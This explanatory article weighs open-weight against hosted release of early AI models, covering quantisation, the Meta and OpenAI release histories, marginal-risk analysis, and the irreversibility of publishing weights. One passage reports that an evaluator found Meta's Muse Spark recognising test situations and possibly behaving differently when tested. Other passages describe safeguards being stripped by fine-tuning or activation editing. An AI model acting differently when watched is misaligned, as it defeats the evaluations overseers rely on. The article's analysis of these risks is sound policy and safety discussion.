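# Releasing early AI models openly or keeping them hosted: the arguments, and what local and offline use changes

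## What open release, early version and local use mean

A company can let other people use its AI model in two ways. It can host the model on its own servers and answer requests through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests), as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. Or it can publish the model as files that anyone may download, as Meta did with its Llama models.

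The choice between open release and hosting affects safety because a developer can monitor, limit and cut off use of a model on its own servers, but not use of a copy on someone else's computer. The choice comes up most often with small and early models, because they are the most likely to fit on a private machine and a developer that has kept back a stronger model gives up less by publishing them.

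### Weights, and what developers do with them

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Whoever has the weights can run the model. Developers usually call them "parameters" when counting them, so a 30-billion-parameter model has roughly 30 billion weights.

Training starts with a long stage in which a base model learns to predict text. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into one that follows instructions, carries out tasks and refuses certain requests. *Introducing gpt-oss* lists two stages of post-training for the two models OpenAI released openly in 2025. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. The other was a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens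 whatever scored well.

Fine-tuning, in the general sense, is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. It costs far less than the original training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do it. Some safeguards against misuse, such as a trained tendency to refuse, are stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model receives them and can alter them through fine-tuning. A filter on the model's inputs and outputs is a separate program that stays with whoever hosts the model.

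Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits, so that the model fits on smaller hardware. The arithmetic is simple:

memory in gigabytes ≈ weights in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, needs 810 gigabytes of memory at its original 16 bits per weight and 405 at eight, according to Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025). *Beyond Release*, their paper, adds about a fifth for the memory a model uses while it works. Muse Glimmer, a Meta model with 30 billion weights, would normally need about 55 gigabytes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta's engineers got it under 20, partly by cutting each weight to four bits, and it now runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Meta itself reports little or no loss on one kind of work, agentic tasks, in which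 a model works through many steps with software tools. Solaiman and colleagues caution that compression can reduce performance and that the best technique depends on the task.

### The range of release options

AI models range from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, only the developer's own staff use the model. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software analyst firm RedMonk, notes that Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, one of its Llama models. At the next level, the developer also gives access to vetted partners, but to nobody else. A developer may stop there out of caution. RedMonk writes that Anthropic declined to make its Mythos model public because it feared that attackers would find and exploit software flaws with almost no effort.

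With public hosted access, anyone who signs up can use the model, often at a price per token (a word or part of a word), but the weights stay on the provider's servers. "Restricted deployment" means any arrangement that gives outsiders only hosted access, whether the provider serves everyone or only users it has checked.

In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights, but the licence may still set conditions. Meta gave Muse Glimmer a permissive open-source licence, while Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, put one size of its Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence and kept commercial restrictions on a far larger one. Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some fashion, which covers varying degrees of openness. A licence also does little to prevent misuse. It gives the developer grounds to sue a company that breaks the terms, but someone who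 ignores them can still run the model, and whether copyright applies to weights at all is legally unsettled.

A fully open release includes the training data and code as well as the weights. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, wants developers to meet the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires the code, the tools and either the training data or a thorough, auditable account of it. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), Landay argues that with the weights alone, people can run a model without learning how its makers built it or why it behaves as it does: "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." This objection is strong for scientific study but matters less for misuse, since a person needs only the weights to run or fine-tune a model. Open release therefore means publishing the weights,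 with or without the data and code.

A developer can also widen access gradually through a staged release, moving from small models to large ones, from a few users to many, or from hosted access to open weights.

### How OpenAI and Meta changed course

Few developers have kept the same release policy. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-1 in 2018, withheld those of GPT-2 in 2019 but released them nine months later, and kept GPT-3 closed in 2020. In spring 2025 its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced a new open model in a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025). Lightcap said that startups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data.

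In July OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss indefinitely over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. OpenAI published the model in two sizes on 5 August. The smaller has 21 billion parameters and needs 16 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a consumer laptop. The larger has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single Nvidia processor. Both perform close to OpenAI's closed models o3-mini and o4-mini, according to Jackson (2025) in *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019*.

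Meta moved from open to closed release, then loosened access somewhat. It released Llama 4 openly in April 2025. Its next model, Muse Spark, arrived in April 2026 with no weights to download. Meta ran it in its own apps and offered selected partners a "private preview" through an API. This made it more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals, as Kahn (2026) observed in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. The company said it hoped to open later versions. In July it added a paid tier for developers, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1*.

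On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer. Chan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also promised developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Three weeks later Meta released Muse Spark 1.3. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to open version 1.3 but still planned to open 1.2.

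Meta has since kept the promise. It released the weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model is version 1.2, according to the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). The licence sets limited commercial terms, under which many developers pay nothing. Three days earlier, Meta had introduced a stronger series through its API and coding tool, describing it in *Muse Wonder* (2026) as its most capable yet.

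RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish a model's weights 10 to 14 days after announcing it, while American developers, when they publish weights at all, have often taken a hundred days or more. The reasons for these delays are harder to establish than their length. RedMonk thinks the delays once came largely from safety reviews and now come more from commercial motives. That is an analyst's interpretation, and in at least one recent case, the postponement of gpt-oss, the developer gave security as the reason.

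### Three meanings of "early version"

People who argue for or against a developer opening its early models can mean three different things. Meta's 2026 releases include an example of each.

An early version may be a smaller model that comes out before the full one, as Muse Glimmer came out before the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The safety question is then how much of the larger model's ability the smaller one has. Size is an imperfect guide to this, because distillation, which trains a weaker model on data generated by a stronger one, passes on some of the stronger model's skill. Meta trained Glimmer this way on data from its Muse Spark models. A small model also runs on far more machines, so more people can use whatever ability it has.

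The phrase can also mean a preview, which is a version the developer releases while still testing it or before general release. The main safety concern is what the developer has yet to find out about the model. Before Muse Spark went into its private preview, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that it recognised test situations more often than any model Apollo had observed. This makes test results harder to trust, since a model may behave differently when it can tell a test from real use. Meta found initial evidence of such an effect in a small subset of its alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and judged that this should not block the release, as Kahn reported. A company can later alter or withdraw a hosted preview, but if it has published the weights, it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

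An early version can also be a model that a newer one has replaced, as Muse Spark 1.2 had been by the time its weights were released. By then the developer has watched people use the model and knows more about how it goes wrong. The safety question becomes how much harm the release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible, which is called marginal risk.

A superseded model is one that its own developer has improved on, but it may still be a step up for anyone who wants to run a model privately. On the day Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2, the company had already moved on to better models, but it could still call the release the most capable open-weight model from the United States. For marginal risk, the useful comparison is with what people could already download or use elsewhere. The model's age matters less than the capability gap, which is the time by which the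 best open models trail the best closed ones.

### Four ways of running an open model

Open weights do not imply local use. Solaiman and colleagues point out that people also need hardware, skill and usable software before they can use a published model. They estimated that, at early-2025 prices, the graphics processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B would cost at least $200,000, and those for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open model, $256,000. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, its weights would take up 1,400 gigabytes, and RedMonk considers it impractical to run locally.

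A great deal of open-model use goes through other companies' servers. According to a report cited by RedMonk, Chinese open models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in 2026. These figures cover only hosted use, so they don't measure how much people run models on their own machines.

Someone who wants to use an open model has four options, which differ in who else can see or stop the use.

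- **Another company's hosted service.** The user sends requests to a firm that runs the published weights, much as with a closed model, except that the host need not be the developer. For Muse Spark Open, Meta named seven such platforms on the first day, among them Together AI, Groq and OpenRouter.
- **Rented cloud machines.** The user hires servers, usually by the hour, and installs the weights there. The cloud company knows its customer, but the user controls the model and any filters around it.
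- **One's own connected machine.** The model runs on hardware that the user controls, and the computer is still online, so that software around the model can search the web or fetch updates.
- **One's own machine, offline.** The same set-up with no network connection.

The common term "self-hosting" is broader than local use. Solaiman and colleagues use it for running a model either on one's own hardware or on rented cloud servers. Local use means running a model only on hardware that the user controls.

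The hardware suitable for running models locally is changing. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and Meta ran it on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bits each, the weights would take up about 1,630 gigabytes, more than the 1,024 gigabytes the two Macs have together, so the version Meta ran on them must use fewer bits per weight. The model uses only 42 billion of its parameters for each token, which lets a desktop machine produce text at a usable speed even though all 816 billion must be held in memory. In Meta's tests, with everything running on the two machines, the model fixed bugs and added features in an iPhone app and cut video footage in an editing program.

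Those Macs first had to download the weights, but running the model after that requires no internet connection. A user can take the machine offline, or copy the files to one that has never been online, and the developer has no way of knowing that the model is in use.

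## The case for releasing early versions openly

The main supporters of open release accept that it carries risks. They argue that it spreads a useful technology widely and adds little to the harm people can already do with other models, especially when the released model is small or better ones already exist.

### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations published an open letter urging US policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Microsoft organised it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Nvidia's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists the first signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic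 were missing. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, and the list in Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), includes OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

The signatories had two possible US measures to worry about. Lawmakers had proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI models, and the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open models over alleged theft of American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026).

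The letter's signatories first argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They want organisations to keep the most powerful models for the hardest problems and run cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. On this view, a small model is the right choice for most work, and its developer does users a real service by publishing it.

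Second, the signatories argue that open weights increase competition among model developers and among companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications, which lowers prices. Third, they say customers gain control because they can adapt a model, keep their own data, run the model where they like and avoid depending on one supplier. They also contend that defenders against cyberattacks need open models.

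They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They don't think these risks justify a ban.

Many signatories have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers that run them, and other signatories would pay less for AI. The letter also contains no figures for the benefits or for the risk the signatories concede.

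### How to measure marginal risk

The usual approach is to estimate the marginal risk of a release. By January 2025, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was broad agreement that this was the right way to judge the risks of openness. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had set out the method in six steps, which an analyst repeats for each kind of misuse:

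1. **Identify the threat.** Say who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a government would go about it differently.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** Find out how much of this harm people already do without open models.
3. **Establish the existing defences.** Spam filters, for example, catch many fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Ask what open models let people do that they couldn't already do, and whether the existing defences would stop it.
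5. **Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.** Open models may themselves contribute to those defences.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** These include guesses about how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adapt.

The baseline can also be a hosted release of the same model. The analyst then has to examine how well the host's safeguards work, since users sometimes get past them.

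Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases and reached opposite conclusions about the marginal risk. They judged it low in the first, in which attackers use a model to find software flaws automatically. Attackers already had good tools for this, the researchers knew of no one who had done it successfully with an open model, and defenders could use the same models and had better access to the systems.

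The second case was fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but open image models could be fine-tuned to depict a chosen person, and someone with no skill could then use the fine-tuned model. People had already used these models to harm real victims, and many of the models ran on an iPhone or a MacBook. The marginal risk was considerable, and defence looked hard. So even a model small enough to run on a phone can add a great deal of risk if it makes a harmful act much easier than before.

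The conclusion about software flaws is out of date, and an analyst following the six steps today would have to redo the fourth. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that by February 2026 AI agents could find previously unknown vulnerabilities, and that there was more evidence of attackers using AI.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their framework and found six incomplete. They said the six could still be right, but were not enough on their own to show that open models had increased the risk. They acknowledged that their framework can't weigh risks against benefits or deal with dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

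### Why the method favours small early versions

The calculation behind the method is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

If someone who wants to do harm can already download a stronger model, run it just as easily and remove its safeguards with no more effort, a weaker model gives that person nothing new. The marginal risk of releasing it is then close to zero, even if it could do damage as the only model available. Any benefit to honest users is enough to justify publishing it.

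Meta released Muse Glimmer when more capable open models were already available. By Lambert's count in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), more than 20 Chinese open models were better than the best Western ones until Meta and the American company Reflection released stronger models in mid-October 2026. Anyone looking for the most capable model to misuse therefore had no reason to choose Glimmer. But people can run Glimmer on one personal computer, which they can't do with the largest Chinese models, so for local misuse the fair comparison is with the best model that already runs on the same hardware.

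OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it published gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a well-equipped attacker and fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a system to find hidden text. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's High danger level. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

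Some open developers would turn this reasoning into a general policy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. It recommends the most intensive testing for an open model that surpasses the best closed ones, but only simplified evaluation and industry self-governance for a model well below the frontier. Z.AI publishes open models, so it would benefit from the lighter rules.

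The argument that releasing a model adds little risk because a similar one is already available depends on conditions that may not hold. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined a related argument, that a company can relax its safeguards because a rival's model lacks them. This holds only if malicious users know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Accidental harm, such as from bad health advice, also grows with the number of people who use a model, whatever else is available. A well-known company that publishes a model with convenient software may therefore add some risk even if the model can do nothing new.

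### How small increases add up

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each estimate is right and each increase looked acceptable at the time. Kapoor and Bommasani were both in the group that wrote the report containing this warning, so one can read the warning as a refinement of their method as much as an attack on it.

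Suppose a test scores models that run on a laptop from 0 to 100 on how much they help a novice with some dangerous task. Experts agree that nobody should publish a laptop model that scores 60 or more. The highest-scoring public one scores 40. Five developers each follow the same rule, which is to publish a model if it scores no more than five points above the highest-scoring public one.

| Release | Score | Points above the previous best | Points above the starting level |
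|---|---|---|---|
| Already public | 40 | – | – |
| A | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 49 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 54 | 5 | 14 |
| D | 58 | 4 | 18 |
| E | 62 | 4 | 22 |

All five obey the rule, and by the end a laptop model has passed the agreed limit. The rule has no stopping point, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If the developers had instead agreed to stay within 15 points of the starting level, they would have stopped after C.

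The table also shows why individual developers find the marginal argument persuasive. Once D is public, the fifth developer can prevent only the last four points of risk by holding back, and will bear the whole commercial cost of doing so. Marginal risk correctly measures what one company can achieve by holding back, but it works badly as the only rule for everyone because nobody then tracks the total risk.

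Supporters of early releases can partly answer this by pointing out that a model that scores 50 and comes out after D doesn't raise the best available score, so it adds nothing to the last column. This argument applies when people can already download a better model and run it as easily, but not to every model that is behind the frontier. All five releases in the table could trail far behind the best hosted models and still, between them, bring a dangerous ability to ordinary laptops.

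The fact that a harm would have happened anyway does not always settle who is responsible for it. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model in a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so gpt-oss changed little compared with existing models. However, the best models in the test were within five points of the estimated score of human experts, and comparing the models only with each other would miss how far the whole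 group had advanced.

Developers can reduce this problem by reporting two comparisons, one with the models now available and one with either a fixed date or a world without modern AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which comparison they use. By Williams and colleagues' reading, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 took competitors' models into account. Tse and colleagues accept the objection and ask developers to review from time to time whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release.

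### Research that needs the weights

Someone with hosted access can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, but they set the terms and choose the methods. Many safety experiments require more access, because a researcher may have to read the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) or change its weights and see what happens. Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, relies heavily on both.

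Wallace and colleagues, for example, needed to retrain gpt-oss without restrictions for their study. A hosted service set up to prevent misuse would have had good reason to block them.

Other experiments test whether removing dangerous material from the training data works better than adding safeguards afterwards. Researchers build models both ways, then fine-tune each on harmful examples. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the data can be ten times as effective at resisting such attacks. Researchers have also attacked "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Tse and colleagues report undoing leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. They also did it by editing the model's activations directly, which isn't possible through an ordinary chat service.

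Researchers have also measured the "safety gap", the difference between what a model will do with its safeguards in place and what it can do without them. Measuring it requires stripping the safeguards from models of several sizes. Tse and colleagues report that the gap widens as models get larger, which gives some support for publishing small models first, but also a reason not to assume that findings about them will hold for large ones.

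Researchers who download a model's weights can keep using the same version. Providers of hosted models regularly retire old versions, and after that nobody else can repeat an experiment on them, as Kapoor and colleagues note. If the model is small, a laboratory can also run it without expensive processors.

None of this proves that the weights must be public. Wallace and his colleagues worked at OpenAI and did their study before the release. A developer could instead give the weights only to selected outsiders, though it would then choose its own critics. Researchers also need the training data to trace how a bias got into a model or to check whether it was trained on the questions in a test, and most open developers don't release that data.

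### Concentration of power

Another argument for open release is that it gives more people control over AI. The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model will and won't do for everyone who uses it. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to the power of social media platforms over public speech, and value open models because other people can change those decisions. They also worry that if thousands of applications depend on the same model, one flaw will affect them all, much as the Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities in widely used processors affected many computers.

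AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) takes the argument furthest, warning of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies automate their work with tools that they can only rent from a handful of companies and can't inspect or adapt. As evidence of demand for open models, it notes that by August 2025 developers had shared 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 38,000 of Mistral's models.

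Those figures show that many people adapt open models and that most start from a few families. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in a popular open model can spread to everything built on it.

Open release also leaves much of the industry as concentrated as before. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few firms can do it, and they can stop publishing their models at any time, as Meta did for a time. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration among the suppliers of chips and computing power. Users can keep the copy they already have and fall back on it if a supplier raises its prices or withdraws, but they have no right to the next model.

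For early versions, this argument conflicts with the one from marginal risk. The weaker a model is compared with those already public, the less risk its release adds, but the less it reduces the leading companies' dominance. The AI Frontiers commentary objects to the compromise many developers have settled on, which is to publish models behind the frontier and keep the best ones closed. The July letter suggests a way to reconcile the two arguments. If most work doesn't need the strongest model, a somewhat weaker one that people own is a real alternative for most purposes. How well this works depends on the capability gap between the published model and the newest one. If the gap is small, the published model is still a serious competitor, but it is also closer to having the capabilities that made the developer cautious about the newest one.

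Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that most capable open models are Chinese and that the rest of the world would keep downloading them if American developers withdrew. He grants that users can often remove the safeguards and that no one can recall the weights, but concludes that the United States should pay its developers to produce safer open models. It could spend tens of billions of dollars on rewards for models that meet set standards of performance and safety. His argument is strongest against a ban in one country, which would leave foreign models in circulation. It is much weaker as a defence of any particular release, because releasing another American model doesn't remove the Chinese models people have downloaded.

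### Evidence before restriction

The signatories of the July letter want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The AI Frontiers commentary proposes such a rule, under which governments would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that they couldn't reduce with less burdensome measures. They would weigh how confident they were in the evidence as well as how bad the harm might be. The commentary argues that restrictions are certain to impose burdens, while many of the predicted catastrophes remain speculative, and that society doesn't limit access to electricity or the web on such grounds.

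Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive data. Waiting for proof of harm is riskier with open weights than with most other products because a developer can't withdraw weights after publishing them.

The evidence can also change quickly. In August 2025 the AI Frontiers commentary argued that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages, and cited the first *International AI Safety Report* on how uncertain the main risks were. Six months later, the report's second edition reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests didn't demonstrate harm, but the risk is hard to dismiss as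 speculation.

Testing before release eases the problem of timing, because it can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer still has the only copy of the model. The AI Frontiers commentary would accept a rule requiring developers to get an outside evaluation of a frontier model before releasing it and to explain in writing why they decided to publish.

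## The case for keeping early versions on the developer's servers

Tests before release find only the dangers someone thinks to look for. Supporters of hosting worry most about the dangers that tests miss and that are discovered once people are using a model. If the model is still on the developer's servers then, the developer can respond to them.

### Why OpenAI hosted GPT-3

In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API and gave three reasons for not publishing the weights (OpenAI, 2020). First, selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations apart from big companies could have used them without the API. Third, an API made it easier to respond to misuse, which OpenAI considered hard to predict. With an open release, it wrote, "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful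 applications".

In March 2024, OpenAI quoted this reasoning in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was gathering views on open weights (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI repeated the reasons about money and misuse but not the one about size. The reason about misuse doesn't depend on hardware, but the one about size is now much weaker for early versions because many of them run on a laptop.

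Hosting gave OpenAI several ways to limit what people did with GPT-3. The company started with a private trial, reviewed each customer's application before it could go live, and said it would cut off anyone who used the model for harassment or spam. Two years later, OpenAI reported that misuse had often differed from what it had feared most. OpenAI isn't neutral, since it sells hosted access, but the finding supports its case for hosting. If it had published GPT-3 in 2020 with safeguards against the misuse it expected, some of them would have been aimed at the wrong threats.

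### Seger and colleagues: "at least not initially"

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that developers should not publish the weights of highly capable models, "at least not initially". They expected such models soon, and thought some might help people to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They accepted that open release had so far done much more good than harm, and they didn't claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish.

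Under the proposal, a developer that finds a serious threat, and benefits too small to justify it, would first choose some other form of access. It could publish the weights later, once society has better defences. Developers would also test what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model, and governments would enforce such precautions when the stakes were high enough.

Seger and colleagues argued that other kinds of access could provide many of the benefits of open weights. A developer could give auditors private access, offer researchers an API that exposes more of the model, or let selected groups download the weights under an agreement. Such access partly answers the complaint that safety research needs the weights, but they admitted that it creates problems. A company with too many requests may favour researchers it knows, or those whose work suits its commercial interests. Even independent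 researchers can study only what the company permits. Seger and colleagues suggested that a body representing several interests could decide who gets access.

Weights shared with a selected group can also leak to the public. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model case by case, and someone leaked them within about a week.

Seger and colleagues thought open release did less to counter the concentration of power than its supporters claimed. A developer that publishes a model can build outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. They put more hope in regulation by democratic governments and in citizens' assemblies that advise on major decisions. These may give the public more say in the long run, but they depend on companies and governments setting them up, while someone who has downloaded a model already has some control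 over it.

### What Anthropic asked for in July 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the July open letter on the company's website, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

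His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he thinks publishing weights makes no difference to that danger. His second concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models themselves may have serious alignment problems. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones in these respects, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. He still rejected banning American businesses from using open models. He wrote that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses and that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition.

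Amodei asked for three other measures:

- tighter controls to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
- action against industrial-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety testing of all "sufficiently capable models, open and closed".

The tests would check for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He thought the tests should establish whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it, and that nobody should decide this in advance. He added that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

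Closed developers stand to benefit financially from closer scrutiny of open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that rules resulting from that scrutiny could entrench the largest companies.

Amodei's proposal would let a developer publish many early versions. A small model might fall below the threshold for testing, and a larger one might pass the tests. He didn't specify the threshold or what should happen to an open model that fails. A mistaken pass would matter more for open weights, since the test is the last chance to hold the model back.

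### Which early versions the argument covers

Most people who argue for hosting apply the argument only to models above some level of danger. In its NTIA comment, OpenAI wanted developers to assess catastrophic risks for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, whether they planned to host or publish them. It did not expect such assessments for cheaper models, because it thought they were much less likely to be dangerous and testing could use up a substantial part of their budget. That was a reasonable rule in 2024, but cost is a poor guide to the capability of an early version distilled from a much larger model.

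*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes dividing AI systems into three tiers. The first is for learning and contains small models with deliberately limited abilities, whose weights anyone may download. The second is for research and development, with identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. The third contains frontier systems, which only vetted organisations can use and whose weights stay private. Regulators or a standards body would set the tiers, and a system would go into the highest tier indicated by any of four criteria: its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record.

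Under these rules, a small model doesn't automatically qualify for open release. If it can act for long periods without supervision, its autonomy score moves it towards the top tier even when its other scores are modest. Autonomy is hard to score for open weights because it depends partly on the software around the model. Toh and Jain themselves point out that anyone who downloads a model can build it into an autonomous agent.

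Seger and colleagues also warn against treating a model as safe because better ones exist. They chose the term "highly capable" over "frontier" because the frontier keeps moving, and a model that has fallen behind it may still be able to do serious harm. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security, describes releasing the weights of a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction as irresponsible, and opposes any promise to publish regardless of what testing finds.

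These arguments favour deciding model by model whether to publish the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly argues that publishing some models' weights might allow severe misuse, while keeping other models closed might hold back science or concentrate a great deal of power.

### A choice that works in only one direction

A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are out. Tse and colleagues call this asymmetry a defining feature of managing the risks of open weights. Meta kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed until it had moved on to newer models, then published it, and cannot undo the release if it comes to regret it.

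OpenAI faced the same problem when it postponed gpt-oss in July 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests and that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as Gizmodo reported. Aidan Clark, who led the research, said "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder (2025). The delay lasted less than four weeks and would have been worthwhile if the extra tests had found something serious.

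According to Toh and Jain, a developer that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, slow down heavy users, revoke access, patch the model and retire it after release. The developer can't do any of this with copies that people have downloaded. It can take down its download page, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, accept that ending a service can make a model much harder to obtain. But nobody has a reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

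Google's Gemma, a family of open models, shows that withdrawing a model from one place may achieve little. In the autumn of 2025 someone asked Gemma whether the US senator Marsha Blackburn had been accused of rape. It invented an affair with a state trooper that involved "non-consensual acts", and made up links to news articles as evidence. Blackburn complained to Google on 31 October, and within hours the company announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google said it did so because people who were not developers had been asking the model factual questions, according to Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*.

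Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API or download the published weights and run the model themselves (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*). Blackburn objected to this in a second letter on 21 November (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire*). She wrote that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications and that the model "has not been contained". She demanded that Google shut its models down until it could control them.

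Google chose to leave the weights up and never attempted a full recall. Whitwam thought the right prompts could get almost any model to produce falsehoods. But if Google had wanted to meet Blackburn's demand, it could have done so only for the copies on its own servers. By her figures, people had downloaded Gemma more than 200 million times.

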